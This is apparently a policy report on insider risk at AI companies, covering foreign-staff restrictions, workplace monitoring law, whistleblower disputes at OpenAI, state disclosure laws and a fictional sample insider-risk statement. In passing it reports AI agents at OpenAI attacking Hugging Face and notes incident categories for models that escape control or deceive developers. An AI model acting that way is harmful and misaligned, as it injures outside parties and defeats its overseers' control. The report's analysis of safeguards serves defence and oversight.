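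These plans don't entitle a company to turn foreigners away. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export rules to justify demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the export rules, so the rules would not have required OpenAI to restrict Abdulrahman Alfozan, a permanent resident since 2020.

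The government can also suddenly restrict which employees may use a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Until the department lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic had to keep foreign staff away from models that some of them may have been responsible for making safe.

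### Monitoring a reviewer in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a legal ground for each use of personal data, to collect no more than it needs and to tell staff what it collects. An employee's consent rarely counts as a ground, because few people feel free to refuse their boss. Companies usually rely instead on their legitimate interest in security, which they must weigh against the employee's privacy.

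The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows checks of criminal records only under official control or where European or national law permits them, so a company may be unable to run the same search on a reviewer in Dublin or Paris as on one in Texas. Some countries add more conditions. A German company with a works council, which represents the staff, needs the council's agreement before it introduces monitoring software.

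In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Romanian engineer whose employer had fired him after reading private messages he sent from a work account. It did so partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages.

Under these rules, a company could fairly easily justify logging which flagged conversations a reviewer opens, and for which case, but it would be much harder to justify recording all her keystrokes. The EU AI Act also bans most software that infers workers' emotions, which rules out one way of looking for disgruntled staff. Data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions, so a person should examine an alert before the company suspends anyone.

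### The dispute over foreign staff

Alfozan's arrest in October 2026 revived an argument about whether foreigners should work at American AI companies at all. Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that wants democratic oversight of AI. Mint reports that she told Fox News that inadequate federal oversight of these companies threatened national security, and that she warned about their foreign employees. She said a spy didn't have to steal a whole model, because a company's research plans and partners were valuable too. She is right about that, and prosecutors in the Alfozan case describe recordings of this kind of information.

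Some Trump administration officials had similar ideas before the arrest. According to Just Security, they had suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept this out of an executive order in June.

The main objection is that companies would lose many of their best people. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. City Journal's *To Stay Competitive, the U.S. Needs a New Immigration Strategy* reports that 33 of the 44 members of Meta's superintelligence unit in 2025 were foreign-born and 21 were Chinese. Many of these researchers would have good offers elsewhere. The economics blogger noahpinion argues in *America is still beating China in the AI race* that pushing Chinese researchers out could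 squander the American lead.

These figures overstate how many people a ban would remove, because a foreign-born researcher may have been an American citizen for decades. They also aren't evidence against Kremer's security argument, since an industry can depend on foreign staff and still face a risk from some of them.

### Does nationality predict espionage?

Katherine Herbig studied only American spies, so her data cannot settle the question, but they do show that citizenship is a poor guarantee of loyalty. Robert Hanssen, Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes were all US citizens, as was Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter manager convicted over his work for Saudi Arabia. But Herbig found that spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties.

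Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, made a broader count in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021). He identified 1,485 people who spied in the United States or committed related crimes between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born and 583 were born American. The yearly chance that the authorities would identify someone as a spy was about one in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents and one in 13.1 million for those born American.

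On these figures, a foreign-born resident was about six times as likely to be identified as a spy. Part of the gap may come from whom investigators choose to pursue. Andrew Kim, a lawyer who studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, found in 2018 that about one in five defendants of Asian heritage was never proven guilty of spying or another serious crime. That was roughly twice the rate among defendants with Western names. But foreign governments also seek out their own citizens and emigrants, so bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

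Even if the sixfold difference is real, nationality is a weak test. Suppose a company of 2,000 people, half of them foreign-born, employs seven spies, six foreign-born and one American-born. If the company treats every foreign-born employee as a suspect, it flags six spies and 994 innocent people, so a flagged person has a 0.6 per cent chance of being a spy. The seventh spy also attracts less attention than before. The number of spies is invented and probably far too high for most companies. With fewer spies, a flagged person would be even less likely to be one.

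Screening by nationality would also fail to prevent much of the harm a reviewer could do. An analyst of any nationality can take a bribe, read a former partner's conversations or loosen a filter out of spite.

The best security argument for asking reviewers about foreign ties is that a government can coerce them by threatening parents who live within its reach. Nationality is an unreliable guide to this risk, since an American citizen may have parents in Tehran and a Chinese citizen's whole family may live in California. In some cases, according to Just Security, US rules on military technology do not treat nationality alone as a bar, and they allow certain transfers after a company has screened an employee for regular travel, business ties or continuing contacts in countries of concern. A company that asked every reviewer with the same access about these ties would learn more than it could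 from nationality alone, and would be on safer legal ground.

### When the suspect is reporting a danger

A whistleblower can look like a malicious insider. A tester might find that her manager has removed a bad result from a safety report, argue with him, copy the original data at night and send encrypted messages to a lawyer. Security software would flag a disgruntled employee, an unusual download and a hidden contact, which are the signs an insider-risk programme is designed to detect. An investigator can't tell from the logs alone whether she is protecting the public or stealing from the company.

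AI companies had faced this conflict before autumn 2026. In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reported that the company had recently advertised for an insider-risk investigator. Aschenbrenner had written a memo criticising the company's security. He later said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment.

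The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It also describes OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot check either account.

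### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the internal design of its models. It found that some of them had set their Signal messages to him to disappear, and a week later it fired all three. These details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, names the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

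The two sides agree that OpenAI fired the three over how they handled information or dealt with outsiders, at least officially. They disagree about almost everything else:

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| What did they do wrong? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | They never gave company secrets to anyone outside |
| Was it about outside safety groups? | The violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator | Korbak and Balesni say that managers cited their contacts with such groups |
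| What about Wang? | No separate public explanation | Managers cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get removed |
| Did raising concerns play a part? | No; the company never fires people for that | Yes; the stated reasons were a pretext |
| Did they get proper reasons? | Individual employment matters are private | Nobody explained in writing what information they had mishandled |

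Most of this comes from KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries an NPR report. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI has not published any evidence of that breach.

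OpenAI has a reasonable case in principle, because a company can't let each employee decide which secrets to share, and a model's design is among the most valuable. Even Anthropic, when it agreed to give the evaluator METR broad access, told its staff not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Disappearing messages also prevent a company from checking what someone disclosed.

The critics' case rests mainly on circumstantial evidence. All three had publicly voiced alarm about AI or OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as the outsiders' contact. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that Wang said she had opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch helps whistleblowers for a living, so he is not a neutral source. Disappearing messages don't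 prove a leak, because many people use them for ordinary privacy.

Wang's alleged offence differs from the other two, yet the company dismissed all three at the same hour. It may have wanted to be rid of three critics, or one investigation may have turned up several violations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. This is a sign of OpenAI's reputation, but few of those outsiders can have seen the evidence.

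Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Constantin reports that they also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Without answers to those questions, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI caught careless insiders, punished critics or did both.

The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking openly, whichever side is right. In their letter, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the researchers warned that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". A reviewer who doesn't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid talking to METR at all.

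### Whom whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees who report serious dangers. The EU AI Act relies on an older European directive for the same purpose. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover the whole United States, but Congress has not passed it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* |
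|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a substantial danger the company has mishandled, or a security flaw that could let someone acquire advanced AI |
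| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a boss, or a colleague with power to act | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a boss or colleague with power to act |
| Status | In force | AI Act reports covered since August 2026 | Pending |

SB 53's whistleblower protections are more likely to cover guardrail reviewers than most other staff, because assessing the dangers the act addresses is often their job. Contractors do not qualify, and an infrastructure engineer who stumbles on the same problem may not either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over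 $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so someone who reports that a colleague takes bribes from fraudsters would have to rely on other laws.

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly.

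The European directive addresses copied documents more directly. It protects people from liability for how they obtained the information they report, as long as obtaining it was not a crime in itself. A tester who kept a copy of a file she was allowed to read would be in a much stronger position than one who broke into a colleague's account.

Under the federal bill, an employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation, and a company could not make her sign those rights away. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with members of both parties in May 2025. He tried to pass it quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it becomes law first, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.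 Grassley could reintroduce it, but his party will then be in the minority because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Congress might also override California's law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that another set of proposals would replace state rules on frontier safety with federal ones, according to the office of a lawmaker who helped write them.

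Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists an outside safety group among the people an employee may inform. If the OpenAI researchers had told Greenblatt about a dangerous model design, neither measure would clearly have protected that conversation. The researchers say they also raised concerns internally about new designs, and SB 53 might protect those warnings if the warnings met its standard for danger.

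### Designs that reduce the conflict

A company can more easily tell a whistleblower from a thief if it gives whistleblowers a safe way to report concerns. Reports should go to an independent board member or an outside ombudsman, because a tester who is already under investigation won't trust the security team. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. A web form on the company's own network would not meet that standard if security staff could look up who had visited it. An outside firm should run the form, and staff should be able to reach it from their own devices.

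Reviewers who work with outside evaluators need a second, ordinary channel for those conversations. The company should name the people they may talk to, list the subjects they may not discuss, such as model architecture, and keep the messages sent through the channel. Reviewers would then know the limits before they spoke, and the company could check their conversations later without asking for their phones.

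Someone outside the employee's chain of command and the security team should review any plan to dismiss a guardrail reviewer who has raised a concern. Some American nuclear operators have panels that check proposed punishments for signs of retaliation. Whoever reviews the dismissal should ask whether the company would have fired a person who broke the same rule but had never complained. Suppose 12 employees broke a rule against using disappearing messages with outsiders, and the company fired only the three who had criticised it. The company would need a good explanation for keeping the other nine.

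The company can suspend the employee's access on full pay during the review. It should then give her written reasons that are specific enough to answer. Federal law would not always require these reasons, since the duty to summarise an investigation's findings applies to outside investigators. At OpenAI, for example, the company's own security team examined the researchers' phones.

Finally, the company should set written limits on how monitoring data is used. Under these limits, investigators could use logs to trace a stolen file or an unauthorised filter change, but not to find out who had contacted a regulator, a journalist or the anonymous reporting channel. Anyone searching for a named employee's records should have to state a reason and get a second person's approval.

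A dishonest employee could abuse whistleblower protection by filing a complaint just before she steals something. The protection should therefore cover her report but leave the company free to punish the theft. If the logs show that she sent a model's weights to a private server, her complaint about a safety test doesn't excuse that, but someone should still investigate the complaint.

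## What must AI companies disclose about insider risk, and what more is demanded?

California and New York have passed laws that make large AI developers publish how they protect model weights from theft, including by their own staff. Neither law requires them to disclose how they vet their guardrail reviewers or who can loosen a filter. Both require a company to report an insider's act to the state only in extreme cases, usually after somebody has been hurt. Some members of Congress want companies to disclose much more, though mainly to the Pentagon.

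A company could disclose a good deal without helping an attacker, including how many filter changes a second person approved. It should keep other details secret, such as what sets off an alert.

### California's clause on insiders

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

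The act requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The word "internal" is the list's only reference to disloyal staff.

A company could probably satisfy this clause with a paragraph about encryption, logs and limits on access. That paragraph might not need to mention background checks, because the clause covers only cybersecurity practices. It also doesn't cover corrupt decisions by reviewers, since they don't involve the weights.

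SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. If a framework promises that two people approve every filter change but engineers routinely make changes alone, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. Under the act, good faith can excuse a misleading statement but not a failure to follow the framework.

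These rules give companies a reason to be vague, because a promise of "two approvers for every change" is easier to break and to check than a promise of "appropriate personnel controls". The maximum fine is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, so companies probably fear the bad publicity more.

A company may redact parts of its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A reader might therefore learn that a passage on staff checks exists without being able to read it.

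### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's clause on model weights almost word for word. But it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company approaches it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

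New York may eventually require more disclosure than California does. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, New York's act creates an AI office within the state's financial regulator, which can issue rules on safety, transparency and incident reporting. The regulator might use that power to ask developers about vetting. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company, which could reveal a foreign state's investment but not an engineer's ties to that state.

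Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An audit could reveal more about insiders than a published framework does, but only if the auditor looks at people as well as models. Testing how a model answers dangerous questions will not show that one engineer can switch off its filter.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about staff, because it includes background checks. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories show their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risk.

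The White House accord of September 2026 is the weakest of the five. The Associated Press reported that month that President Trump and six technology companies had signed it and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. "Internal controls" could include checks on staff, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

| Measure | Who is bound | What it requires on insiders | Who sees it | In force |
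|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | How they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties" | The public, with redactions; the state receives incident reports in confidence | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers active in the state | The same, "in detail" | The public, with redactions; the state receives incident reports in confidence | From 1 January 2027 |
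| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | A yearly independent audit, which may or may not cover staff | The auditor | Passed in 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Security measures, including background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights | The AI Office in full; the public sometimes gets a summary | Since August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began |
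| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, voluntarily | Nothing specific in the reported terms | An external auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### Thefts that nobody has to report

Suppose an engineer copies the weights of a company's best model and sells them to a foreign government. The company finds out a month later, and so far nobody has been hurt. Neither California nor New York would require the company to report the theft, though it may be the most serious insider act an AI company could suffer.

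Both states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and a failed attempt doesn't count. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The remaining categories cover models that escape control or deceive their developers.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition, which also counts the theft of weights if it leads to loss of property. The act can therefore protect an employee whose job is to prevent such a theft, even though the company has no duty to report the theft.

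When a company has to report an incident, California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe one has happened. In both states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's own use of the model. Neither state specifically requires the company to say whether an employee caused the incident.

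The reports are exempt from both states' public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year starting in 2027, and New York's AI office will do the same from 2028. These totals won't help anyone estimate how common malicious insiders are unless the offices choose to count insiders separately from hackers and malfunctions.

### Federal bills that could cancel the state duties

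Federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict, and several proposals in Congress could supersede it. According to Mondaq, *The Great American AI Act*, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would combine federal transparency rules and outside audits with a three-year block on state laws about AI development.

Anthropic privately circulated its own draft, which leaked. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, says the draft would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. In his view, this would undo most of the laws in California, Illinois and New York.

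Wiblin mainly objects that the draft would make it hard to halt a dangerous project, though he grants that Anthropic has reason to distrust a federal government that has been hostile to it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. The changes it had described when Wiblin wrote would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shut-offs, but would not clearly restore the duty to publish.

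The two states' clauses on insiders require little of companies, but they are backed by fines. If a federal law removed them without replacing them, the public would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose. A federal law that required companies to answer a specific question about vetting would improve on both states' laws, so the content of the replacement matters more than which government writes it.

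Federal contracts could also weaken SB 53. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon required a supplier to keep its security arrangements secret, the supplier could argue that SB 53 no longer required it to publish them.

### What members of Congress want to know

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and budget director Russell Vought on 7 October 2026, two days before the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan. The news agency IANS reports that Banks called insider threats at frontier AI companies "a direct risk to military operations". He warned that a malicious insider could reveal how the armed forces use AI, steal model weights or plant a hidden way into defence systems, and cited Linwei Ding's conviction.

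Banks wants the Pentagon to ask AI companies which assets they consider most sensitive, what counterintelligence measures they have and how they control employees' access. He also asked for an assessment of the gaps in their programmes and a briefing for congressional staff. He accepted that the companies already have security programmes but doubted that private industry could handle the problem alone. His letter does not oblige any company to answer.

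A bill that Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had introduced on 29 September would do so. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years.

Those companies would have to describe their vetting, insider-threat measures, access controls and protections against theft or tampering. They would submit this description with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected incidents that materially affected the security of their models, and to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security within 72 hours. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

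Four invented events show how much wider this duty is than the states':

| Event | California and New York | S. 5601, if it became law |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report |
| A reviewer sells users' conversations | No report under these acts, though privacy law may require one | Probably no report |
| An engineer secretly loosens a biological-weapons filter, and a colleague restores it a week later | No report | Probably a report, as sabotage |
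| The loosened filter gives someone expert help to release a pathogen, which kills 60 people | Report | Report |

The bill's main limitation is that it works through military contracts, so it would not apply to a company that sold nothing to the Pentagon, directly or through another supplier. The Vanguard USA notes that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it made with eight companies in May, during a dispute over military use of Claude. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so the public would learn little from them. Like other pending bills, S. 5601 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

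Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has written to the chief executives of five AI companies to ask about attempted thefts of model weights. Attempts are worth asking about because the state laws do not cover them. But a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer, and the executives can reply with only general reassurances.

Some campaigners would go further. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, Amy Kremer of Humans First says the technology sector has far fewer federal safeguards than other industries. Nuclear power is an example that supports her on insider risk, because no American law requires AI companies to vet their guardrail reviewers the way nuclear operators must vet their security staff.

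### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must warn investors about their main risks. This requirement led to one of the more candid public statements about insiders at an AI company. In a filing made before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been, and expected to be, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". According to Constantin, the filing also warned that competitors and foreign state-backed actors could pressure staff after they joined.

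These warnings cover both planted and coerced insiders. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic said either could be used to obtain confidential information, such as details of its models or users' personal data.

Investors should not read too much into the length of the list. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that such filings commonly include many kinds of risk. Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate.

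The sentence about false identities is more informative than most because it describes something that has already happened, whereas "employees could be pressured" would be true of any company. It omits how many impostors applied, how skilled they were, how many Anthropic hired and how it caught them.

### The case for secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that some defences stop working once people know about them. If a company disclosed how many downloads in a night would trigger an alert, a thief could stay just below that number. A published list of the people who review biological-weapons cases would save a foreign intelligence service months of work.

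Reporting small numbers can also expose individuals. Suppose a company reports one deliberate incident in a team of 12, and one member of that team left in March. Her former colleagues, and perhaps her next employer, will conclude that she was responsible, and they may be wrong.

Counts of incidents can also mislead readers. A company that has 20 insider incidents and detects two would look much safer than one that has ten and detects nine. If investors or journalists punished the company that honestly reported nine, its managers would learn to record fewer incidents.

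Secrecy is less useful against insiders than against outsiders, because insiders already know much of what the company is hiding. An engineer knows whether she can change a safety filter on her own, so keeping that fact from the public mainly protects the company from embarrassment.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Security engineers have long used this principle, and it can help a company decide which safeguards to disclose. A company can safely announce a two-person rule, because an engineer who knows that a second person must approve her change still needs the approval. The announcement may also deter some people. An alert threshold should stay secret, because an insider who knows it can stay below it.

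### The case for openness

If companies publish nothing that outsiders can check, nobody outside can tell whether an insider-risk programme is effective or just well publicised. Anthropic says it vets its staff strictly, and OpenAI says it controls personnel risks. Both claims could be true, but a reader has no way to compare them.

Voluntary disclosure does not solve this, because companies choose what to reveal. After AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, ten House members from both parties wrote in a letter of 15 September that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*). Their letter was about AI agents, but companies have at least as much reason to be selective about human insiders, because an insider case can embarrass the managers who hired the person.

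Publication also lets outsiders notice when a company lowers its standards. According to the forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic complained after Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 standard that it had weakened its protection against insiders, among other commitments, without frankly acknowledging it. Anthropic did disclose the gap, so the complaint about candour seems overstated. The critic could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had published both.

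The government has kept some of its own arrangements secret too. A June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that this access is subject to protections against insider risk, among other things. These protections matter because officials who test a model become insiders.

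Outsiders could not judge how good the protections were because the government kept the framework behind the order confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. They have a strong case for publishing the rules, such as who may open a model and who checks that person, but a weaker one for publishing the classified tests that decide which models the order covers. A hostile state could learn from those tests which abilities the government fears most.

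### Three levels of disclosure

An older Senate bill offers a way to give different audiences different information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*, the National Security Agency would write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft, sabotage and espionage. The agency would also send Congress two reports, each with a public version.

AI companies could divide their information in a similar way, depending on whether it would still be safe once an attacker had read it:

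| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of guardrail reviewers vetted, and what the checks cover | Public | Outsiders can compare companies, and impostors may be deterred |
| Share of guardrail changes with a second approver | Public | The rule works even if everyone knows about it |
| Outside audit results | Public, once the company has had time to fix what the auditor found | Readers need evidence from someone other than the company |
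| Yearly incident counts, by broad type | Public | Researchers could begin to estimate how common incidents are |
| A full account of each incident | Regulator | It may identify people or reveal a weakness |
| Results of secret tests for each team | Regulator | They would show an attacker which team to approach |
| Counterintelligence measures and the most sensitive assets | Regulator | A government can compare companies, but spies could use the list as a map |
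| Alert thresholds and the requests used to test filters | Secret, though an auditor may inspect them on site | They lose their value once known |
| Reviewers' names and open investigations | Secret, apart from police and courts | Publication could endanger staff or warn a suspect |

The middle level creates its own security risk. A regulator that held the counterintelligence plans of five AI companies would be a better target for spies than any one of them, and its staff would need vetting too. California addresses part of this problem by requiring its Office of Emergency Services to restrict companies' reports on internal use of their models to people who need to see them. A regulator could reduce the risk further by reading the most sensitive documents at the company's office and taking no copies.

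### A model disclosure

A useful public statement could fit on one page. The company below does not exist, and every figure is invented.

**Example AI: insider-risk statement for 2027 (fictional)**

*A guardrail role is any job whose holder can change a guardrail, close an alert about misuse or see unpublished weaknesses. An outside auditor checked these figures.*

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Employees in guardrail roles | 240 |
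| Of these, passed every check before receiving access | 228 (95%) |
| Contractors in guardrail roles | 900 |
| Of these, identity confirmed in the past year | 630 (70%) |
| Changes to guardrails in use | 1,500 |
| Of these, approved by a second person before taking effect | 1,440 (96%) |
| Emergency changes made by one person | 60; a second person reviewed 54 within a day |
| Faulty changes planted as a test | 50; approvers rejected 44 |
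| Approved changes that the auditor rechecked at random | 150; in three, the approver had not opened the file |
| Confirmed insider incidents | 9, of which 6 were careless and 3 deliberate |
| Median time from an incident to its discovery | 34 days |

A careful reader could learn a lot from the statement, even though it doesn't include alert thresholds, anyone's name or which team is weakest.

The most obvious problem is that Example AI has not recently confirmed the identity of 270 of its contractors, which is more people than it employs in guardrail roles. A journalist who saw only the 95 per cent figure would have missed this.

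The planted tests are better evidence about approvals than the 96 per cent figure. Approvers passed six of the 50 faulty changes, or 12 per cent. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 24 per cent. If engineers had proposed ten harmful changes during the year, one or two would probably have got through. Readers cannot tell from the statement how many harmful changes engineers did propose.

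The auditor's sample suggests that some changes were approved without a real review. Three out of 150 is 2 per cent, which would mean about 29 of the 1,440 approved changes, though the margin of error is again wide. The six emergency changes that nobody reviewed within a day are also worth asking about, because a dishonest engineer would want her change to be among them.

A count of nine incidents in a single year means little because it leaves out any that Example AI failed to notice. The count becomes useful when it can be compared with a second year's. If it rose to 15 while the time to discovery fell from 34 days to 12, better detection would be a likely explanation. If it fell to four while approvers approved more of the planted changes, readers would have reason to suspect that the company was missing incidents.

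A company could still make itself look better by choosing whom to count. Suppose Example AI leaves out 60 infrastructure engineers who can also alter the filters, and has fully vetted only 15 of them. Including them would lower the vetted share from 95 per cent to 81 per cent (243 out of 300). The auditor should therefore check who is missing from the count as well as the arithmetic. An embedded evaluator might notice the omission sooner.

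If Example AI included the statement in its framework, a false figure could violate California's ban on misleading statements. A listed company that misled its investors could also face claims from them.

One line, that 30 per cent of contractors had no recent identity check, would show an impostor where to apply. Example AI could give that figure to a regulator immediately and publish it six months later, whether or not it had fixed the problem by then. The delay would protect the company while it checked the 270 contractors, and the fixed date would stop it from keeping an embarrassing number secret for good.
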